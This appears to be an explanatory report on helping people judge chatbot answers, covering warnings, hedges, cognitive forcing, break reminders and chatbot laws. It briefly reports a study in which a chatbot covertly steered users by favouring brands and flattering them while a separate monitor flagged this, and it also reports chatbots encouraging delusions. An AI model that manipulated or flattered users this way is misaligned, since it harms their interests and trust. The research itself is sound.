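They should also include a chatbot that gives accurate, balanced advice. Orchinik and Rand note that conversations with AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but their experiments did not test whether the warning weakens that kind of persuasion too. If it does, the warning would protect people from a manipulative chatbot but make them less willing to listen to an honest one.

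## Can people be helped to catch wrong answers without rejecting right ones?

If researchers plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count only how many people accept those errors, a blunt warning can seem to work even when it leaves people with fewer right answers overall.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right. A user who rejects an answer works out their own, and gets it right 60% of the time. With no warning, the user accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. They work out the other four themselves and get 2.4 right on average, for a total of 90.4 correct answers. The table compares this with a blunt warning and with a cue that draws attention to doubtful answers. All the figures are invented.

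| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 88 | 8 | 88 + 0.6 × 4 = 90.4 |
| Blunt warning | 78 | 6 | 78 + 0.6 × 16 = 87.6 |
| Targeted cue | 88 | 4 | 88 + 0.6 × 8 = 92.8 |

The blunt warning reduces overreliance by a quarter, but the user would have done better by accepting all 100 answers. The cue helps because every additional answer it leads the user to reject is wrong.

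When a user who is right 60% of the time rejects a wrong answer, they gain 0.6 of a correct result on average, and when they reject a right one, they lose 0.4. Extra rejections therefore increase the number of correct results only if they include more than two wrong answers for every three right ones. The blunt warning leads users to reject two more wrong answers and ten more right ones, so it leaves them with fewer correct results. It makes sense to overrule a chatbot only on questions where the user is more likely to be right than the chatbot is. Someone who is right 60% of the time should seldom overrule a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

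### Suspicion and discernment

A study of reliance needs two error rates. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. In the example, the blunt warning lowers overreliance from 80% to 60% but raises underreliance from 2% to 13%. The cue halves overreliance without changing underreliance.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, explains why people who accept fewer wrong answers often reject more right ones. In this model, every answer gives the user some doubt, wrong answers give more on average, and the user rejects an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Discernment depends on how much the user's doubt differs between wrong and right answers, and the user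 can improve it only by learning something that helps tell the two kinds of answer apart.

The theory measures discernment as

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. (This is a different quantity from the standardised effect *d*.) Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of zero. In the example, it is 1.17 with no warning, 0.86 with the blunt warning and 2.26 with the cue.

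Even a warning that didn't affect how well the user told right answers from wrong ones would leave this user with fewer correct results. If it lowered the threshold until the user rejected four wrong answers, as the blunt warning does, the user would also reject seven right ones and end up with 89.6 correct results, still fewer than the 90.4 without a warning. This user's level of suspicion was already about right for getting the most correct results. The conclusion would change if a wrong answer did far more harm than a right one did good, as with drug doses.

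### A disclaimer, highlighting and hints

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of help, measuring how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. The researchers gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the law school entrance test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, then saw advice based on GPT-4o's output and answered again. Half of the logic advice was wrong.

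One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth got hints, which were arguments or calculations that led towards an answer without stating it.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jar estimates, advice counts as good if it was closer to the true number than the participant's own estimate, and as accepted if the participant moved more than halfway towards it.

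| | Logic: accepted right advice | Logic: accepted wrong advice | Jars: accepted good advice | Jars: accepted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Hints | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and hints significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. If highlighting had the same effects with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would lose seven right answers for every wrong one they avoided.

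Only the disclaimer, the plainest of the three interventions, significantly improved the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, from 1.17 to 1.62, and only on the logic questions. This result probably shouldn't be relied on, because it was the only one of 12 such comparisons to reach significance, with a *p*-value of 0.04. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the experiment asked them not to consult anything else, so any benefit must have come from thinking harder.

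A more basic problem with highlighting is that a word's probability doesn't measure whether a claim is true. The colours marked words with a probability below about 61%, with a stronger shade below about 37%. But a model can give "roughly" a low probability because "about" would fit equally well, while giving a false number a probability close to 100%. A reader who uses the colours to find errors will then check the wrong words.

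The hints left people to do the last step of the jar calculation themselves. Many apparently didn't, and people given hints accepted good and bad advice equally often. Relative to their time on the original question, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the plain version.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had judged the advice correctly. Bo and colleagues found that, on the logic questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. A design that relies on users to check when they feel unsure would miss many of the cases that need checking.

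### Hedges, explanations and sources

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker, statistically nonsignificant effects.

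A hedge is useful to the extent that it appears on wrong answers more often than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot that is right 90% of the time hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 8.5, of which four are wrong, so a hedged answer has a 47% chance of being wrong. The user in the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time alone, would do slightly better to use their own answer. If the chatbot instead hedges on 20% of its right answers, a hedged answer has an 18% chance of being wrong, and the user would do better to accept hedged answers too unless checking them is easy.

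Readers can check an explanation for flaws, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were. In a second experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people relied more on both right and wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

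Sources, unlike explanations, give the reader something outside the answer to compare it with. Contradictions have a similar advantage, because anyone can spot them without knowing the subject. Phrasing an assessment as a question may also help. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people showed better discernment when an AI system did this than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

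Descriptions of an AI's weak spots, which Blanchard and colleagues found promising, directly target people's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiments behind that finding, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people judge fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. People who read the descriptions caught more of the AI's failures and also relied on it more where it was accurate, whereas a general warning can't do both. But someone has to know the weak spots first, and a description written for one model may be wrong about its successor a few months later.

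### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is supposed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones by making them use what they already know. When users have to answer first, the useful step is comparing their answer with the AI's, because if the two differ, at least one is wrong.

Suppose, as before, that the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 60%, independently of each other, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 54 questions out of 100. All 10 of the AI's errors are among the other 46, so the user knows which answers to check. But on those 46 questions the AI is right 36 times and the user only six, so a user who sticks to their own answer will usually be wrong. They need another way to find out who is right, and they have already had to answer all 100 questions, which is the work they wanted the chatbot to save them.

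The early evidence came from simpler AI systems that recommended a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested designs that made people wait for the recommendation, ask to see it or commit to an answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did. They mostly helped people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

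More recent results are weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer pieces of work. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five AI-written documents, including a persuasive essay and a set of council minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans, and the errors carried over into the drafts. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted people as overreliant if they had missed the error.

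In Ghosh and colleagues' study, none of the exercises did significantly better than the "Proceed" button at reducing overreliance, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add an exercise. They conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective, but the only significant difference was between that exercise and the one about a failing step.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures. It reverses the ranking of all four groups, linking the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than the button (odds ratio 0.45), although the exercise had higher raw accuracy. It also makes feedback look more accurate on the documents with errors, where the raw figures show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded accuracy the wrong way round, though the published figures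 aren't enough to confirm this. If so, the exercise more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with the button.

Participants were no better at picking the winner. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the assumptions exercise alone produced the most accurate feedback in the raw figures.

Forcing has also failed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-participant study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition, which fits the 2021 result. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing increased people's bias towards the machine.

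Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by favouring a brand or flattering them. A cartoon dog on the screen, run by separate software, warned some of them when it detected steering. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without any help and 53.7% when warned at the moment of detection. When they also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefing people about the tricks beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the steered recommendations.

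With about 30 people in each group, the trial can't show that the written response did harm, but it gives no reason to add one. The successful warning did not make people better at reporting manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message. Because the percentages count only steered recommendations, they don't show whether the warning also made people less likely to follow sound ones.

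The evidence that cognitive forcing helps comes largely from short decision tasks and from people who like to think hard. The people who most need help may treat the extra step as something to get through.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people often skip checking an AI's answer because the benefit is too small to justify the effort, which would help explain many of these results. In five studies with 731 participants, summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it.

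A pupil might need ten minutes to solve an equation but only 20 seconds to check a chatbot's solution by putting the number back into the equation, so a pupil who cares about the mark will probably do it. But to find out whether a chatbot's summary of a 40-page contract left out an important clause, the reader has to read the contract, and then there was no point in asking for a summary.

The hints in the jar experiment fit this account, because many people thought working out the advice wasn't worth the effort. The contrast between the tissue images, which people could check at a glance, and the Estonian maths puzzles, which they couldn't, also fits.

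Warnings and forcing make people more willing to check an AI's answers, but designers can also make each check easier. If a chatbot quotes the relevant clause beside each line of its summary and links to the page, the reader can check that line in seconds. This helps readers catch invented statements, but it gives them very little help in noticing clauses the chatbot left out.

### People who overrule good answers

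In some settings, people give too little attention to AI. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and an AI system's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

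Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they improved on the AI, getting 62% right, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the estimate was 50%.

People made less effort when the AI was confident but still didn't follow it enough, apparently because they put too much faith in their own initial views. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas getting people to weigh the AI's estimates properly would add only 0.1. A warning about AI errors would have addressed the wrong problem. This pattern may be limited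 to amateurs, since an earlier study found that radiologists undervalued the AI but did not overrate themselves.

A second experiment tested ways of dividing decisions between people and an AI. People who saw the AI's estimates and made every decision were right 72.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, combined accuracy was 74.9%, and hiding the AI's estimates on the remaining cases barely changed it (74.7%). Among people who made every decision, showing three levels of confidence instead of exact estimates worked equally well (72.5%), so a simple red, yellow and green signal might be enough.

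With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. Based on how these participants responded in 2024, the researchers predict that people who saw its estimates and made the final decisions would classify 83.0% correctly. Nobody has run that experiment with real participants, and people may have learned to defer to AI more since 2024. But the prediction illustrates how overruling an AI reduces accuracy more as the AI improves.

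Overreliance on chatbots can still be a serious problem. Participants in this study got a calibrated number with every statement and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Chatbots rarely give such a number, and people often consult a chatbot because they have no view of their own to be overconfident about.

### When errors become rare

Someone who checks every answer finds one error in ten checks if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and one in 50 if it is right 98% of the time. At some point the checking costs more than it saves. Let *p*, *B* and *L* have the same meaning as in the condition for blunt warnings: the share of answers that are right, the benefit of using a right answer and the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *k* the chance that it catches an error if there is one, and *f* the chance that it turns the user against a right answer by mistake.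 Checking pays if

*k*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *fpB*.

If the check takes no time or effort (*c* = 0) and works no better than guessing (*k* = *f*), this condition reduces to the earlier one, *L*/*B* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a wrong answer takes an hour to put right, and a check takes two minutes, catches three in four errors and never misleads. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, each check saves an average of 4.5 minutes of correction, so it is worth the two minutes. At 98%, it saves less than a minute and isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*kL*), where *c* is the time a check takes, *k* is the share of errors it catches and *L* is the time a wrong answer takes to put right. Here that is about 4.4%. If a wrong answer takes an eight-hour working day to put right, the break-even rate drops to about 0.6%, and checking is worthwhile even when the chatbot is right 98% of the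 time.

People who check less as chatbots improve may therefore be behaving sensibly. Signal-detection theory also supports this. The user in the earlier example has a *d*′ of 1.17 and gets 60% right alone. When one answer in ten is wrong, the threshold that gives this user the most correct results catches about 17% of the errors. When one in 50 is wrong, the best threshold catches less than 1% of them. People who miss nearly every rare error in an experiment are therefore not necessarily being careless. This reasoning does not apply when somebody else bears the loss, as when a hurried adviser passes on a wrong answer to a client.

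Telling people which answers to check can make checking save more time than it takes. The imperfect detector from the discussion of medicine alerts flags 50 answers in 1,000, including 10 of the 20 errors. If an error again loses the user an hour, checking all 1,000 answers takes 2,000 minutes and saves 900. Checking only the flagged answers takes 100 minutes and saves 450. Half the errors go unchecked, but the user saves nearly six hours overall instead of losing more than 18.

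All of this assumes that users know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, which they can't reliably learn from a few successful tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Each set of questions began with one that at least one leading model had got wrong, so everyday error rates are probably lower. Still, someone who gets one good answer on a new kind of task has learned less about the next answer than they might think.

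Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. People can often catch these errors at a glance, so the check takes only a few seconds (*c*) and even a small loss justifies it. A prompt to count the objects, shown beside an answer about a photograph, would add very little burden and would not affect the chatbot's other answers.

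## Do break reminders and time limits suit chatbots?

People may say that someone relies on AI too much if they copy a wrong answer from a chatbot, or if they spend more and more of their evenings chatting but never act on a false statement. A timer can only help with the long evenings, because someone can copy a wrong answer within seconds of opening the chatbot, long before any break reminder appears.

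In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of what people write online about chatbots, some users described the embarrassment of handing in AI-written work that contained invented facts. Suppose one of them was a student who asked for five references at 11.50 pm, pasted them into an essay and submitted it at 11.55. A break reminder set to appear after an hour would have come too late. One set to appear after two minutes would have suggested a rest, but the student needed to look up the references.

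Another user had exchanged "almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot" and had grown attached to it. At half a minute per message, that is more than 100 hours. A time limit might have helped this person, but fact-checking would not have, because every message could have been accurate.

Time spent also becomes a poorer guide to reliance as chatbots do more by themselves. When OpenAI announced its break reminder, it wrote that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent could book a doctor's appointment while the user was out of the app. A user who never checks the booking relies completely on ChatGPT for it but spends almost no time using the app.

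### What companies have introduced

OpenAI's August 2025 break reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", but none for ending the conversation. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify how long a session must last to trigger a reminder, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear.

Most of the later changes were for teenagers. By July 2026, teenagers who spent a long time in ChatGPT were getting more frequent reminders, and parents could set quiet hours, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). A month later, the company put these features into a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, the model in that version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

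In October 2025, Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. From 25 November, under-18s could no longer have open-ended conversations with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The time limit was therefore a step towards a ban and lasted less than a month.

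Rules for minors also depend on identifying which users are minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

None of these measures has a published result. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't say how many people stop chatting when they see a reminder, or whether they come back ten minutes later. There also seems to be no published trial of a break reminder or session limit on a chatbot. Dataconomy reported that Character.AI had fewer users under 18 after it introduced several measures, including notifications of time spent. But the company introduced them together, without a comparison group, so the decline can't be attributed to the notifications.

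Character.AI may never publish better evidence of how teenagers responded to the limit. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the assets for sale include its accounts and chat logs, which might contain that evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's privacy. OpenAI has said that it will measure teenagers' use and publish what it learns.

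### Is time the problem?

Without trials of limits, the case for them rests on evidence that heavy use is harmful. The study people cite most often is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 adults by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day.

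The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small advantages for voice, but only after adjusting for how long people chatted. Voice itself affected chatting time, as people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing only people who chatted equally long can therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, which loses the benefit of randomising.

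People who chatted for longer ended the four weeks lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But they chose how long to chat, so something else may have caused both the longer chats and the worse outcomes. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 go through a break-up in the second week. They then chat for 15 minutes a day and score 3 out of 4 for loneliness, while the other 80 chat for five minutes and score 2. Chat time and loneliness are perfectly correlated, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week doesn't change that, because the break-ups came later. A timer that cut the 20 back to five minutes would not undo the break-ups that made them lonely.

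Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of chatbot use a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so a two-hour limit would have affected hardly anyone. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out that the associations were also small, and that there was no group without a chatbot.

A longer study also leaves the cause unclear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link between chatbot use and well-being of about −0.02, which is very weak. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same time, so some participants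 may have turned to a chatbot because they had fewer people to see.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group (22%) said they had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 from the word-game group (62%) who said they had kept playing.

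So a few weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't hook most people. But these recruits had not sought out a companion, and they earned bonuses on top of their pay for taking part nearly every day. Six of the 65 were still using Replika at the follow-up, and a problem that affects only a small minority could easily go unnoticed among them. Keeping up a habit also isn't itself a harm. 62% of people went on playing Wordle, and nobody treats that as a reason to add break reminders to the game.

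### Taking the chatbot away

The most useful evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the effect was still there two weeks after the block ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change detectably. However, participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. They got $80 for complying with the two-week block and $5.71 for the single day, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared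 with 14% of the two-week group.

This trial is the best evidence so far that using a chatbot less can help, but it gives little support to timers. The effect on loneliness was no larger for heavier daily users (a coefficient of 0.002), who should have gained the most from losing AI if time spent caused the harm. It was larger for people who had had their accounts for longer. The estimate for daily use is imprecise, and judging by its *p*-value the true figure could be around 0.09 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the average effect. Daily minutes may therefore matter somewhat, but nothing in the trial suggests that limits should be based on them.

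People's explanation for seeing more of others also fits a ban better than a limit. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. A person who can't use AI at all has to find someone to ask, but a person limited to two hours a day could still ask the chatbot for a recipe, which takes only a few minutes.

Surveys may not accurately show whether a limit reduces later use. Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant.

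### When a pause gets in the way

A timed reminder can arrive at a terrible moment. A woman who has been telling a chatbot for an hour that she doesn't want to live could read "is this a good time for a break?" as a hint that she should leave, and a hard limit would cut her off. When OpenAI announced the reminder, it also promised "being there when you're struggling", which conflicts with suggesting a break in this kind of conversation.

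Yet a person in distress sometimes needs to stop using a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking, and an interruption might be what most helps someone in that position. Some users in the study of online posts had given up AI because it was harming their mental health. A timer measures only time, so it can't distinguish people who need a break from those who don't. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced a measure based on content, which passes sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. A reminder could use the same signal to decide when to offer a helpline or a message to a friend instead of suggesting a break.

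People can also dismiss the reminder, as slot-machine players nearly always did with theirs. Gamblers are an extreme comparison, and a reminder may still help someone who has lost track of time and would be glad to stop. The social media limits that worked were chosen by the users themselves and could not easily be undone. A polite question is much weaker than those limits when a chatbot user wants to keep talking.

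Because break reminders appear at fixed intervals during a session, a programmer who spends three hours fixing a fault with ChatGPT's help gets them, while somebody who opens it 30 times a day for two minutes, to ask whether a text message sounded rude, might never see one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 and found a correlation of 0.53 between how often people used chatbots and how dependent they felt, and of 0.35 between an increase in use over time and feeling dependent. Frequent use may therefore be a warning sign, even when each visit is short.

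Those are correlations between people's own answers, and someone who feels dependent may notice each visit more. They still make one of OpenAI's measures of success, whether users return daily, look ambiguous. The company says it pays attention to daily returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but they could equally show that users find it hard to stay away.

### What a limit would need to target

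Few users seem to have the problem that break reminders are meant to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 60% of these people have long sessions, as do 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that software looking for signs of attachment in the messages would flag 70% of the attached users with long sessions and 1% of the others.

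| What triggers the reminder | Attached users who see it | Other users who see it | Share of recipients who are attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long session | 900 | 49,925 | 1.8% |
| A long session with signs of attachment | 630 | 499 | 56% |

If a reminder is triggered only by time spent, about 55 people who don't need it see it for each person who might, so users are likely to learn to dismiss it. Using the content of messages as well removes 99% of those false alarms but misses another 270 people who might need the reminder. It also requires software to assess intimate conversations for signs of weakness, and a company that profits from users' attachment could use the same signals to deepen it.

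A limit could instead depend on how someone uses a chatbot over weeks. Frequent visits, a steady rise in use and a growing share of conversations about the user's feelings may all be better triggers than a long afternoon of programming. Character.AI's eventual rule for teenagers restricted a kind of conversation rather than total minutes, and left other uses of the app open. For adults, the nearest equivalent would be a limit that users set for themselves on companion chat, with a day's delay before they could raise it and an exception for anyone in crisis. This design borrows from limits that worked for social media, but nobody has tried it on chatbots.

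OpenAI's version for teenagers also has a reminder that does not depend on time. It appears when a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, and points them to a mode that works through the problem in steps. It could reach a student five minutes before a deadline, whom a break reminder would miss, although a student in that much of a hurry may well decline the offer.

Users can also get around a limit in one app by opening another. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 services because blocking ChatGPT alone would have left the other 35 available. A limit set on the phone or computer could cover all of them, but the device would have even less information than the chatbot about what the person was doing.

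## What governments require, and the dispute over compelled warnings

American legislators are proposing rules for chatbots without waiting for trials of reminders or any other measure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026. Some would put a warning label on AI systems. Others would make companies tell users, sometimes repeatedly, that they are talking to a machine. The newest would change the system itself by forbidding chatbots to behave in certain ways.

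| Rule | What it requires | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's A3411 | A notice that outputs may be inaccurate | All users of generative AI | The governor vetoed it in November 2026 |
| New York's companion law | A notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours | All users of companion chatbots | In force since November 2025 |
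| California's SB 243 | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | Users the company knows are minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Companion laws in ten other states | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; timing varies | All users, with extra rules for minors in most states | Hawaii's is in force; nine start in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Everyone | Applies from August 2026 |
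| New York's S9051B | No flattery, claims to have feelings or other "unsafe" features | Users under 18 | Signed in October 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 |

### An accuracy notice on every AI system

Two New York legislators, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, introduced A3411 after Meta's AI system generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. The bill passed almost unanimously in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty was up to $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice, so a company that omitted it from a product with a million New York users could in theory have owed $1 billion.

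The sponsors could fairly say they were asking for very little. Campbell (2026) notes in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that ChatGPT already shows an accuracy warning. Grok, the chatbot on X, had one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type. The bill would have required companies like Grok's to do what ChatGPT already does, and Vanel said he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different products.

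The sponsors had also softened the bill. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) reproduces the first version, which called for a "warning" that would "consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The final version replaced "warning" with "notice" and dropped "consistently" and "inappropriate".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Governor Kathy Hochul in August to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) quoted the older wording, and some of its objections depended on that wording, such as the concern that "consistently apprise" could require a voice assistant to speak a warning before every answer. Other objections also applied to the final text, including that voice-only products have no screen to display a warning and that the bill counted violations by "instance" without defining the term. CCIA also argued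 that constant repetition leads people to ignore a warning, citing cookie notices and the alarms on nurses' equipment.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* accepted that transparency was a legitimate goal but objected that the notice would apply whether or not a system could do any harm. Hochul gave a similar reason when she announced her veto on 20 November, calling the bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all". She said it would reach artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which might violate federal protections for free speech.

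She objects to the bill's breadth, which a narrower bill could address. A notice required only on answers about health, law and money would not appear on answers about dragons. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor in 2027.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

New York's companion law requires chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires this reminder only for known minors, and it must also suggest a break. Adults in California must get a disclosure only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that all 12 states with companion laws require disclosure, though some require it only at the outset and others require it repeatedly.

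The laws also define companion chatbots differently. Most cover chatbots that act like people and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which seems to include ChatGPT. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt bots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service.

These reminders are unlikely to change behaviour much. A banner with the same message had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and most people's use is far shorter than the three-hour interval. Honesty is still a reason for disclosure, whether or not it reduces the time customers spend chatting, because a company shouldn't let a lonely customer believe that a person is writing back.

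All 12 laws also require companies to detect messages about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, which is closer to an in-context prompt. Oregon also requires companies to draw on clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. Most states add duties for minors, such as blocking sexual content and giving parents tools to manage screen time.

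In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require two kinds of pop-up. One would ask users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and the other would remind them that they were talking to AI when the company detected signs of overdependence. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is less demanding. It doesn't require reminders at set intervals, and companies don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

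### Banning features for children

Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, about three weeks before she vetoed the accuracy notice. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the law bars companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it is a real person with emotions or a genuine relationship with the child. The attorney general can sue for damages, and a court could shut the chatbot down.

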